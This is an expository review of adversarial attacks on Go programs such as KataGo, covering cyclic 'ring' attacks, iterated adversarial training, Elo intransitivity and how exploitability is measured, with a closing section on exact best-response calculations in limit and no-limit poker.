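A test for a specific weakness in the program should give the adversary no more computation per move than the victim. The test is stricter if the adversary gets much less, as in the matches where it had 64 visits and the victim had 512.

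To measure how well search protects the victim, an experimenter can keep the adversary's visits fixed and increase the victim's. The adversary may then do worse partly because it predicts the victim's moves less accurately. Repeating some matches with an adversary that partially simulates the victim's search would show how much of the decline comes from these worse predictions. The simulation can grow with the victim's budget without exceeding it.

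Comparing how exploitable two programs are requires setting a training budget for each attacker. *NashPG* (2025), a study of games with hidden information, trains a new attacker for 10,000 updates against each version of a program it tests. Equal updates are easy to set, but they take more compute against a victim that searches heavily. With equal GPU-days, that victim's attacker would have fewer games to learn from. Reporting games, updates and GPU-days together lets readers see whether a program resisted the attack or only slowed the attacker's training.

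The budget must also be large enough. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with up to thousands of players, checks that its attackers' results change by less than 1% over the last 50 rounds of training. It also trains three kinds of attacker and uses the highest result. A flat training curve is useful evidence but can mislead, as base-adversary's long plateau nearly did. An experimenter who has to stop during such a plateau can report only how much training was done without producing a successful attack.

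## Can a rating such as Elo reveal exploitability?

A rating gives each player a single number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. This assumes that results are *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. KataGo's results are not transitive. Amateurs beat base-adversary, base-adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so any ranking of the three gets at least one of these matches wrong.

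Elo can't reveal that KataGo is exploitable. KataGo's rating comes from games against ordinary opponents, and it stays high as long as few of them know how to exploit KataGo. Base-adversary's novice rank on KGS, about 17 kyu, doesn't reveal KataGo's weakness either.

### Fitting ratings to a cycle

Suppose three players form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, and each beats the next 90% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Each player here wins 90% of its games against one opponent and 10% against the other, so it wins half overall. Equal ratings predict that same total, so all three players get the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for every match. It would do the same if each player beat the next 60% or 100% of the time.

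When a cycle is less symmetric, the ratings depend on who else is playing. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent that a player beats will raise the player's rating. The table shows how many games each player is expected to win if twelve players each play one another once. It uses base-adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits and two invented figures, a 99.9% win rate for KataGo against an amateur and a 95% win rate for the amateur against the adversary.

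| Players | KataGo | Each amateur | Each adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KataGo, 10 amateurs, 1 adversary | 10.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 KataGo, 1 amateur, 10 adversaries | 1.3 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

When everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by total wins. KataGo comes first in the group with many people and hardly any adversaries, and last in the other group, even though the head-to-head win rates are the same in both. Public servers resemble the first group.

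### Telling an exploit from a stronger player

Wang and colleagues use the cycle to test whether an adversary is simply the stronger player. A better training method might produce a program that beats KataGo with a fraction of the compute. That program would also beat the amateurs who lose to KataGo, whereas base-adversary loses to them.

The test can work even when the adversary rarely wins. Base-adversary won only 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. In the comments on the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of Wang's co-authors calculated that, if results were transitive, a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3,245 and rank in the top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so the same score against it should imply an even higher rating. But the adversary loses to the co-author, who is a weak amateur.

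In the games against people, the adversary's search predicted moves as if its opponents were KataGo playing without search, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because their adversaries transfer poorly even from one KataGo network to another.

Cycles can also appear by chance in small matches. If each pair of three equally strong players plays an odd number of games, with no draws, the match winners will form a cycle a quarter of the time. The results between KataGo and base-adversary are far too lopsided for this to be a concern.

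An attack can exploit a weakness and still fail the test, because it may not produce a cycle in which the attacker beats the AI, the AI beats weaker players, and those players beat the attacker. When Pelrine beat KataGo by hand, for example, no cycle would have appeared, because he is a strong player and most amateurs who lose to KataGo would lose to him too.

### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

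Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy become more transitive as skill rises. They compare such a game to a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at each level. Mediocre players have many styles that beat one another in cycles. Few such styles remain near optimal play, and results there depend mostly on skill.

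"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player first arranges stones on its own half of the board as a code that identifies its strategy. Each then reads the other's code and looks up the pair in a fixed table that sets the winner, and the other player resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of this length. The strategies are all weak, and nobody would play this way.

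The evidence that cycles become rarer near the top is experimental. The team sampled about 1,000 players for each game by running standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, then grouped them by *Nash clustering*. This method finds a mixture of players that no single player in the sample beats on average, puts the members of that mixture in the first cluster, and repeats the process with the remaining players. Large clusters indicate many cycles. In the real games the team tested, the clusters were largest at middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

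Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against the hypothesis that cycles become rare as play approaches the optimum. KataGo beats professionals, yet it loses to a novice-level program that amateurs can beat. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Czarnecki's team, who tested Go on a 3×3 board, which is small enough for a computer to solve, and whose sample of search programs included no player trained to beat a particular opponent. KataGo can also be far better than any human and still far from optimal, in which case cycles might become rare only at a level that no program has reached.

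Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that learning algorithms may be more affected by cycles than people are. A program trained to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is otherwise very weak.

The Go results are evidence against the hope that programs become harder to exploit as they improve. The transformer and the small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained both became more vulnerable to base-adversary as they grew stronger. By the end of its training, the pass-adversary beat base-victim almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against the weaker checkpoint 127, when neither opponent searched. Based on ratings, we would expect it to win more often against the weaker opponent.

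Base-adversary showed a similar pattern partway through its training, when its win rate fell against checkpoint 39, the earliest network it had faced. The expert on Wang's team thinks checkpoint 39 didn't understand the attack any better than later networks did. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some happened to save its stones.

### Separating the transitive part from the cyclic part

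Balduzzi and colleagues describe a way to split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. The first step is to convert each win rate into an Elo difference. Write d(A, B) for the number of points by which A appears stronger than B in their own match. Ratings can reproduce the whole table only if, for every three players,

d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(C, A) = 0

In the example with KataGo, the amateur and the adversary, the three differences are 1,200, 512 and 623 points. All are positive, so they can't add up to zero.

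The method, called a *Hodge decomposition*, gives each player a rating equal to its average difference from everyone in the table, including a difference of 0 from itself. KataGo is 1,200 points above the amateur and 623 below the adversary, so its rating is (1,200 − 623 + 0) / 3, or 192. The adversary gets 37 and the amateur −229. The differences between these ratings are the transitive part, and the rest of each original difference is the cyclic part.

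| Match | Elo difference | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo over amateur | 1,200 | 422 | 778 |
| Amateur over adversary | 512 | −266 | 778 |
| Adversary over KataGo | 623 | −155 | 778 |

The transitive part alone makes KataGo a 71% favourite against the adversary, although it actually wins 2.7% of those games.

To predict cyclic results, Balduzzi's team add at least two further numbers, x and y, to each player's rating. Their *multidimensional Elo*, or mElo, predicts a difference of

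r₁ − r₂ + (x₁y₂ − y₁x₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two players' ratings. If we draw each player's x and y as an arrow from a common centre, the term in brackets is positive when the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. Three equal arrows spaced evenly around a circle therefore produce a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

The team tested this on published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle:

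| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, and mElo picked the right one in all three.

The cyclic part can be above zero even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. These results are transitive, but under Elo the first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, so the differences around the loop don't add up to zero. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) decomposes the table directly instead of forcing the transitive part to fit Elo. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), the resulting system gives each player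 one score for skill and another for consistency.

The extra numbers also require more data. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, examined eight sets of real results, including games by 426,000 Go players, and found that none fits the model behind Elo. Even so, Elo and similar one-number ratings often predicted results better than systems that allow for cycles. Most players had too few games for those systems to estimate their extra numbers well. They did better on the card game Hearthstone, where the data covered only 27 players, who averaged more than 4,600 games each.

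Elo's predictions can be good on average even if they fail completely for games against an adversary, because a few such games hardly affect the average. Whether this counts as a failure of Elo depends on the definition, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) objects that an earlier claim that Elo fails on cyclic results never defined failure precisely.

*Nash averaging*, also proposed by Balduzzi's team, scores each player against the same kind of unbeatable mixture that Nash clustering uses. It solves the problem of copies, since ten identical adversaries share the weight of one. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists this as an advantage of such methods. But KataGo, the amateur and the adversary would all be in the mixture and score the same, so the method doesn't measure how exploitable KataGo is.

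All these methods describe only the players in the table. Before anyone had trained base-adversary, a table of KataGo networks and ordinary opponents could not have contained the cycle involving that adversary. Once the adversary exists, its win rate against KataGo gives a lower bound on exploitability without any ratings.

### How strong is the victim?

Ratings can still show that the victim is strong in ordinary play, which matters because beating a weak program would be unsurprising. Base-victim had no rating from games against top professionals. The table shows how Wang and colleagues estimated its rating when it plays without search, starting from the best human's rating on goratings.org.

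| Player | Change from the previous line | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best human player | | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype, 80,000 visits | +400 | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | +150 | 4,395 |
| An early KataGo network, 80,000 visits | 0 | 4,395 |
| The same KataGo network, 1,600 visits | −834 | 3,561 |
| Base-victim, no search | −823 | 2,738 |

For the first step, the team assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. The early KataGo network was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's final version when both had 1,600 visits, and the team assumed that they would also be about equal at 80,000 visits. The last step comes from a match in which base-victim without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the early KataGo network with 1,600 visits. From sampling error alone, the Elo gap between these two could be anywhere from about 760 to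 900 points.

Two other comparisons support an estimate of roughly professional level. A slightly older KataGo network playing without search ranked between 31st and 35th on KGS, among players from the European top 100. AlphaGo Zero's network, also without search, was rated 3,055 on a similar scale. KGS ranks are a rough guide because people may play casually, cheat with an AI, or play the same bot repeatedly and learn its weaknesses.

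With 8 visits, base-victim's estimated rating rises to 3,063. If the rating then grows by the same amount each time the visits double, reaching 4,500 at 512 visits, it is about 3,780 at 64 visits and 4,020 at 128. This fits the team's estimate of 128 visits for the *superhuman threshold*, the search budget at which the program overtakes every human.

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for KataGo's December 2023 network. At that budget, they estimate its rating as 3,951 and the May 2024 network's as 3,967, both above 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached. These estimates build on the 2,738 figure, so any error in the chain carries over to them. For example, the confidence interval for ELF OpenGo's win rate against the best human, based on 20 games, goes as low as 83%. If that were the true rate, every later estimate would drop by about 120 points,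 which would put the December network below the human record at 64 visits.

An error of that size matters much less at larger search budgets. Tseng estimates base-victim's rating at about 5,124 with 4,096 visits, more than 1,200 points above the human record. Even if the chain were wrong by 1,000 points, the victim in the 97.3% match would still be superhuman in ordinary play.

Tseng's team also checked the transformer program in games against people. They estimated its rating at 3,848 with 65,536 visits and 64 threads, and it reached ninth place on KGS. Its only loss to a professional came after it misplayed a notoriously difficult opening. When the team asked the same player to avoid that opening in a second game, the program won.

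People disagree about whether a program that amateurs can learn to beat should count as superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that it shouldn't. A commenter replied that people were using a strategy that a computer had found with 7% to 14% of KataGo's training compute. The author compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess match and argued that only the match score counts. Ratings can't settle the dispute, because they estimate how KataGo does against people who don't use the strategy.

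### Three anchors, three ratings

A rating obtained through a chain can depend heavily on the *anchor*, the player of known strength at the start. Wang and colleagues found this when they estimated the strength of the AlphaZero replica that Timbers's team had attacked. The replica had never played a human or KataGo, and outsiders couldn't test it because it wasn't public. Its developers had published its results against two older Go programs, Pachi and GnuGo, whose approximate human ranks were known.

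| Anchor | Anchor's approximate rank | Replica's lead, Elo points | Replica's estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 steps of search | 2 dan | 1,868 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 steps of search | At most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| GnuGo | 10 to 11 kyu | 2,099 | 3,174 |

The highest estimate is just below the best human's rating, the middle one is around the world's top 100, and the lowest is around the top 300. The highest and lowest differ by 639 points, a gap at which the stronger of two players would win 97.5% of their games.

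Such long chains are unreliable partly because the gaps are too large to measure directly. A lead of 1,868 points means the weaker player wins about one game in 47,000. Converting between rating scales adds more error. Wang's team translated each anchor's rank into a European rating, added the replica's lead, and converted the result to the world scale using the ratings of a professional who was rated on both.

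Recent evaluations of language models also depend on anchors. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) rate models at chess from 40 games per pair and set the weakest model's rating to 0. To relate these ratings to an outside scale, they play the models against the chess program Stockfish at several skill levels. They warn that the conversion is less reliable for models whose strength falls outside the range of those levels.

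Wang's team also estimated the replica's strength using a fourth reference point, the professional Lee Sedol, who lost four of his five games to an earlier version of AlphaGo. This estimate puts the replica slightly above Lee, but it assumes that AlphaGo's lead over him would be the same if both had one second per move. The replica might therefore be anywhere from a top-300 player to slightly superhuman, so the 65% win rate that Timbers's team achieved against it doesn't show that their attack beat a superhuman program.

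## Does a low win rate against known attacks show that a program is robust?

A low win rate for known adversaries shows that a program can resist them, but a new one may still beat it. Several times, KataGo's developers trained it until the known attacks almost never worked, and a new adversary trained against the improved program then won about half its games or more.

A *fixed* test plays existing adversaries against the defended program. An *adaptive* test first trains an adversary against the defended program, often starting from an existing adversary, and then plays the two against each other. Both give valid lower bounds on exploitability, but the fixed test's bound is usually much weaker because its adversaries learned to beat the program before the defence changed it.

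The same problem exists outside games. *Position* (2025) describes how defences tend to block specific attacks, and attackers then find others. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reruns its search for attacks against each new defence, so it always tests a defence with attacks found after that defence was built.

### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developers began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from handwritten positions based on base-adversary's strategy. Later they added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this method *positional adversarial training*.

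The defence worked well against base-adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. Wang's team then trained base-adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks with this defence. The retrained adversary still won by capturing rings, and it won 47% of 400 games against a victim using 4,096 visits, 128 times as many as in the earlier match.

Similar reversals followed with the next two networks:

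| KataGo network | Attacks known beforehand | Attacks trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Base-adversary: 0 of 50 at 32 visits | Retrained base-adversary: 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | Base-adversary: no wins | Continuous-adversary: 65% at 4,096 visits; gift-adversary: 91% at 512 |
| May 2024 | Continuous-adversary: 3% at 4,096 visits; gift-adversary: 0 of 200 at 512 | Big-adversary: 75% at 4,096 visits |

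Measured by training data, the December 2023 network had 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much. In February 2024, KataGo's developer also added positions from continuous-adversary and gift-adversary. Continuous-adversary's win rate soon collapsed, falling faster than base-adversary's had after the first round of adversarial training.

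Tseng's team trained the retrained base-adversary against the May 2024 network for another 293 GPU-days, producing big-adversary. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training, which they did because games against victims with more search were starting to take too much compute. Testing the network against only the two earlier adversaries would have made it look almost safe.

A fixed test can also miss a weakness that the adversary was built to exploit. KataGo's developer found that older networks, as well as newer ones, misjudge positions from gift-adversary's games. Yet gift-adversary won no games against the older base-victim, even when base-victim had only 4 visits. The developer thinks the adversary had probably specialized in leading the December 2023 network into such positions.

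### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer could also try to find the next attack before anyone else does. In *iterated adversarial training*, the victim learns to beat the latest adversary, the adversary then learns to beat the improved victim, and the cycle repeats. Tseng's team ran nine rounds, starting from base-victim and base-adversary.

During each defence, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The self-play games preserved its skill at normal Go. In preliminary runs, networks often became much weaker at normal Go when more than 20% of their training data came from games against the adversary, and they learned the defence more slowly when the share was 5% or less. Each defence ended when the victim's win rate stopped rising.

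The table shows the compute for each round and how the attack changed.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Change in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Small, living group inside the ring |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Very large group inside |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | Smaller ring, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Small inside group, at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | Larger ring |
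| 6 | 38 | 304 | Little change |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Inside group with kos, most often two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | Usually one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Small, diamond-shaped inside group |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences, which added only 1.3% to base-victim's training. Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it had 256 visits, but rarely reached 100%. Every adversary still used a ring, and the differences between versions hardly matter to a human player. Someone who can beat one version could almost certainly beat them all, but the networks had to learn each one more or less from scratch.

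The team then played every adversary against every victim, and in most pairings the side that had trained later won. With at least 16 visits, a victim could usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped. Each adversary could usually beat the victim it had trained against and all earlier victims.

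The adversary from the last round, a9, beat three victims that had seemed to be exceptions, even at 4,096 visits. Those victims' own adversaries, from rounds 5, 6 and 8, did poorly against them at 16 visits or more, so those matches alone would suggest that the defence had succeeded. Tseng and colleagues think that the three weaker adversaries got stuck refining a mediocre version of the attack.

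The final victim, the hardened network, was still far stronger than any human, though about 107 Elo points weaker than base-victim at 4,096 visits. At that budget, a9 won 59% of its games against the hardened network, which had never trained against it. Two *validation adversaries* not used in the nine rounds, atari-adversary and stall-adversary, also won most of their games against the hardened network at 512 visits.

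### Testing with another program's adversary

Using an adversary that someone has already trained against a different program saves a lot of compute, but the results can be very misleading.

Continuous-adversary, trained against KataGo's official networks, won only 5% of its games against the hardened network. An evaluator with no other adversary might conclude that nine rounds of training had made the network robust. The adversary a9 was trained against the hardened network, yet it won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Atari-adversary was also trained against the hardened network, but it won only 4% against the December 2023 network at 256 visits.

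A high score from a borrowed adversary is still good evidence that a program is exploitable. Ignoring sampling error, the 66% score means that the December network's exploitability is at least 0.16 at 256 visits. The low scores give no useful bound on exploitability.

### Do transformers remove the weakness?

A different kind of network might avoid the weakness without adversarial training. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, while a transformer can relate distant points directly and so might recognize a ring more easily. Cyclic attacks have beaten KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, suggests that the programs' convolutional design could be the common cause.

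Tseng's team trained their transformer, ViT-victim, only on games played by its own networks, so it couldn't have copied the mistake from KataGo. Without any further training, base-adversary won 2.5% of its games against ViT-victim at 512 visits. That rate is low, but a player as weak as base-adversary should win almost no games. After training against ViT-victim, the adversary won 78% of its games even at 65,536 visits.

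The weakness appeared early in ViT-victim's training. It faded each time the team switched to a larger network with fresh random weights, then quickly returned. The retrained adversary also beat the convolutional control-victim easily, so the weakness was not specific to transformers.

The team doubt that adding a few layers to ViT-victim's 16 would help, because the attack works even on 13×13 boards, where relating distant points should be easier. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that trains only against opponents like itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games but fails badly on rings.

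Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with *ResTNet*, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. They trained a ten-block version and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on a million games by strong human players. Each network then played base-adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. Base-adversary won 70.4% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet.

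The published margins of error are about three percentage points, but they are calculated as if the 720 games were independent. If results from the same opening had a correlation of 0.5, the 720 games would provide only as much information as about 46 independent games, and the margins would be 12 or 13 points. A gap of 47 points would still be too large to attribute to chance.

ResTNet therefore seems to handle these positions better. But Ju and colleagues tested it against a fixed adversary, without retraining base-adversary against ResTNet. Before retraining, the same adversary had a much lower win rate against ViT-victim, 2.5%, yet ViT-victim turned out to be highly exploitable. The chosen openings also prevent the adversary from setting up a different kind of ring, which is how the later KataGo attacks succeeded.

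### What does a failed adaptive attack prove?

An adaptive test can miss a weakness if its attack isn't strong enough. Atari-adversary's win rate against the hardened network rose fairly steadily at first and then levelled off. After 1,401 GPU-days, counting its starting checkpoint, it won 4% of games at 4,096 visits and couldn't win at 8,192. The weakness was still there, since a9 won 42% of its games against the same network at 65,536 visits, even though it had trained against victims with at most 512.

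Tseng and colleagues could not tell from the training curve whether atari-adversary had reached its limit or would suddenly improve, as base-adversary had after a few hundred GPU-days of little progress. They had planned to stop training the seventh-round adversary after 200 million steps, but continued because its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at 190 million.

Training can also stall because of a poor schedule. After about 700 GPU-days, the team moved gift-adversary from a victim with 128 visits to one with 256, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply. It recovered when they went back to 128. If they had stopped at the low point, they would have reported a failed attack on a network that later lost 91% of its games.

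How much a failed attack should reassure us depends on how often the same method fails against programs that are in fact vulnerable. In the nine rounds, three adversaries did poorly against victims that a9 later beat. Suppose the method misses a vulnerable program a third of the time, and we were 90% sure beforehand that a program was vulnerable. After one failed attack, we should still be 75% sure:

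(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1) = 0.75

A second failed attack would reduce this to 50% only if the two attacks failed independently, and two runs from the same starting network might get stuck for the same reason. The one-third figure is also rough, because the three adversaries had different training budgets and two of them trained only briefly.

Running the same attack on a program with a known weakness would give a better idea of how often the attack misses weaknesses. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended program is only weak evidence that the program is robust.

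### Mistakes that a person would not make

Win rates also don't show what kind of weakness an adversary has found. Base-victim, for example, usually beats the hardened network simply because it is the better Go player. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a complementary standard, *human robustness*, under which a program should not make losing mistakes that a person would avoid.

The test supposes an observer who knows everything about the game and can let a person of ordinary skill choose some of the program's moves. The program fails if there is any point where this person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. In Go, "much better" can mean winning a game that the program would lose.

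Under this definition, the observer chooses when to hand over to the person, so the person doesn't need to know in advance where the program is weak. The person gets no hindsight, because almost anyone could improve a game after seeing how it ended. The improvement must also be deliberate. A beginner may accidentally spoil a cyclic attack by capturing stones that are already dead, but would stop after learning that the captures were unnecessary.

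The standard applies only to a specified set of opponents. Otherwise, no program could pass, because someone could invent an opponent that plays perfectly against programs and resigns as soon as it detects human help.

None of the defended programs meets even the weakest standard of robustness. An amateur can almost always stop the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring, which has few liberties and no way to escape. A person playing gift-adversary would connect the stones instead of giving two away, and one playing atari-adversary would capture one of the many exposed stones and avoid filling the ring's last liberty.

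A program fails this standard if it makes a single clear blunder, even if the adversary rarely wins. The evaluator needs someone who can judge the position, and a program that hasn't made a clear blunder in the games played so far may still make one later.

### Can people copy the attacks?

Pelrine, the Go expert, studied the adversaries' game records and then played without help from a program. ViT-victim was the easiest of the defended programs for him to beat. Big-adversary's method, which he used against the December 2023 network, was also fairly easy to copy. The main difficulty was building an inside group large enough for the attack but not so large that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

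Continuous-adversary's method was much harder to copy, and doing so took more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the game that Pelrine won, the final threat against the ring also had another obvious purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to examine the danger to the ring. KataGo chose the same losing move when it searched the critical position with 4,096 visits. Continuous-adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat, so it may be exploiting subtler errors that it finds through its access to the victim's network.

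Even one win in more than 20 games is valuable evidence of a weakness, though it would be a poor match result for an adversary, because it shows that a person can exploit KataGo without querying its network. But human attempts alone would have greatly understated the risk from the gift attack, which Pelrine could use only against a victim without search.

### Could enough adversarial training work?

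An imperfect defence can still be useful if it makes attacks require too much compute. Tseng and colleagues report that beating the defended versions took more training compute than beating the original KataGo. The table gives each adversary's total training compute, including the compute used to train the adversaries it started from.

| Victim | Adversary | Training, GPU-days | Share of victim's training compute | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
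|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-victim | Base-adversary | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 network | Retrained base-adversary | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 network | Continuous-adversary | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 network | Big-adversary | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| Hardened network | a9 | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |

Every attack on a defended network used more compute and won less often than base-adversary. Continuous-adversary's lack of variety also suggests that the defence left fewer ways to attack.

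The compute needed for a successful attack doesn't rise steadily with the amount of adversarial training. Big-adversary used less compute than continuous-adversary and won more often, even though it faced a network with more adversarial training. The hardened network even seemed easy to attack at a small search budget. Atari-adversary won over 60% of its games at 256 visits after only 500 GPU-days, sooner than base-adversary learned to exploit the undefended base-victim. All these compute figures are upper limits on what an attack needs.

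The compute used per round rose and fell between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days. This doesn't show whether attacks were becoming harder either, because the team stopped some runs after a high win rate and others after a set amount of training.

A more optimistic argument is that defences need little compute, since none in the nine rounds took more than 85 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program trained against enough attacks might become fully robust, and that the obstacle is the compute needed to find those attacks. *Latent adversarial training* might reduce that compute. It disturbs the network's internal activity during training, so nobody has to find an actual sequence of moves for each failure.

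Nine rounds are too few to rule this out. They do show that defending against one kind of ring gives limited protection against the next, so the collection might have to be enormous. Attackers could also use any more efficient way of finding attacks, and they need only one that the defender hasn't covered.

Other proposals try to avoid the race between attackers and defenders. Some training methods use a varied population of opponents, which might discover the cyclic attack without anyone designing it. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while attackers train against it. The usual measurement uses a frozen victim, so such a program would need a different test, whose result would depend on how quickly each side learns.

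### The KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026

KataGo has improved a great deal since May 2024. In July 2026, the strongest network with a reliable rating on KataGo's training site was a large model released that April. Its rating comes only from games against other KataGo networks, which may inflate the ratings slightly, according to the site. These games also can't show how well the network would do against an adversary.

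Around August 2026, the project also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement by a Go analysis company, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results for cyclic attacks. ViT-victim was also a transformer, so the new design alone is no reason to assume that the weakness has gone.

Nobody appears to have published a match between any of these newer networks and an adversary retrained against it. The other evidence is informal. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with. Players on a computer Go forum still report positions that KataGo misreads so that it can train on them, according to an interview by Lantz in *Go Lives*.

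A newer KataGo feature addresses blind spots during analysis. When a user steps forward to a position where KataGo finds a good move it had missed, the program can store that discovery and use it when the user goes back. The release history in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) lists the feature as an experimental option from October 2025 that is off by default. It helps someone who already suspects a mistake, but KataGo has no user to guide it to the missed move during a match.

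An adaptive test of a current network could start from big-adversary, which needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training. The new test would probably need more compute, because the larger networks use more per visit. Until someone runs one, big-adversary's 75% win rate against the May 2024 network remains the latest published result of this kind for KataGo.

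## How is exploitability measured in other games?

Every exploitability figure for Go is a lower bound, because nobody can calculate a best response. Researchers can calculate the best response exactly for one common form of poker. Poker involves hidden cards, lucky deals and stakes that vary from hand to hand, so researchers measure exploitability by the average amount won per hand instead of the share of games won.

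### Exact best responses in limit poker

In two-player *limit Texas hold'em*, each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and all bets have fixed sizes. Before each hand, one player must bet a *big blind* and the other a *small blind*, which is half as much. The players swap these roles after every hand, so two optimal players would break even.

A best-response calculation works backwards from the end of the hand. For each pair of cards the program under test might hold, it weights each possible result by the probability that the program would have reached that point with those cards. At each of the challenger's decisions, it then takes the action with the highest weighted average. The challenger can't see the program's cards, so it has to make the same choice in all situations that look the same to it.

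The game has 9.17 × 10^17 states, and visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the calculation practical with four shortcuts:

- They grouped states that look the same to an onlooker, who sees only the bets and the shared cards. The calculation then looks up the program's strategy once for each group instead of up to 1,326 times, once for each pair of cards the challenger might hold. They estimate that this made it about 110 times faster.
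- They sorted the hands by strength instead of comparing every possible pair of hands, which made this step 7.7 times faster.
- They treated hands that differ only in their suits as one hand where the difference doesn't matter. This shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5.
- They split the rest into 24,570 independent parts. These take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

Exploitability here is measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750, so its exploitability is 750. A strong professional aims to win at least 50. The table shows five of the programs the team tested from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

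| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished first in the competition but was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean, which it beat by only 3 units. PULPO won a separate event that rewarded total winnings, but a best response would win 399 units per hand against it. So match results are as poor a guide to exploitability in poker as in Go. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who didn't know a program's full strategy in advance would be unlikely to win as much as a best response would.

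Developers build most of these programs by solving a simplified game, called an *abstraction*, that treats similar hands as identical. The exact calculation also showed that, as the solving continued, the programs' exploitability fell steadily in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. A developer who measured progress only in the simplified game would not have noticed that further solving was making the program more exploitable.

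### Local best response in no-limit poker

In *no-limit* hold'em, a player can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the game has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to calculate exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced an approximation called *local best response*, or LBR. It needs no training, but it requires the probability that the program will take each action with each possible hand.

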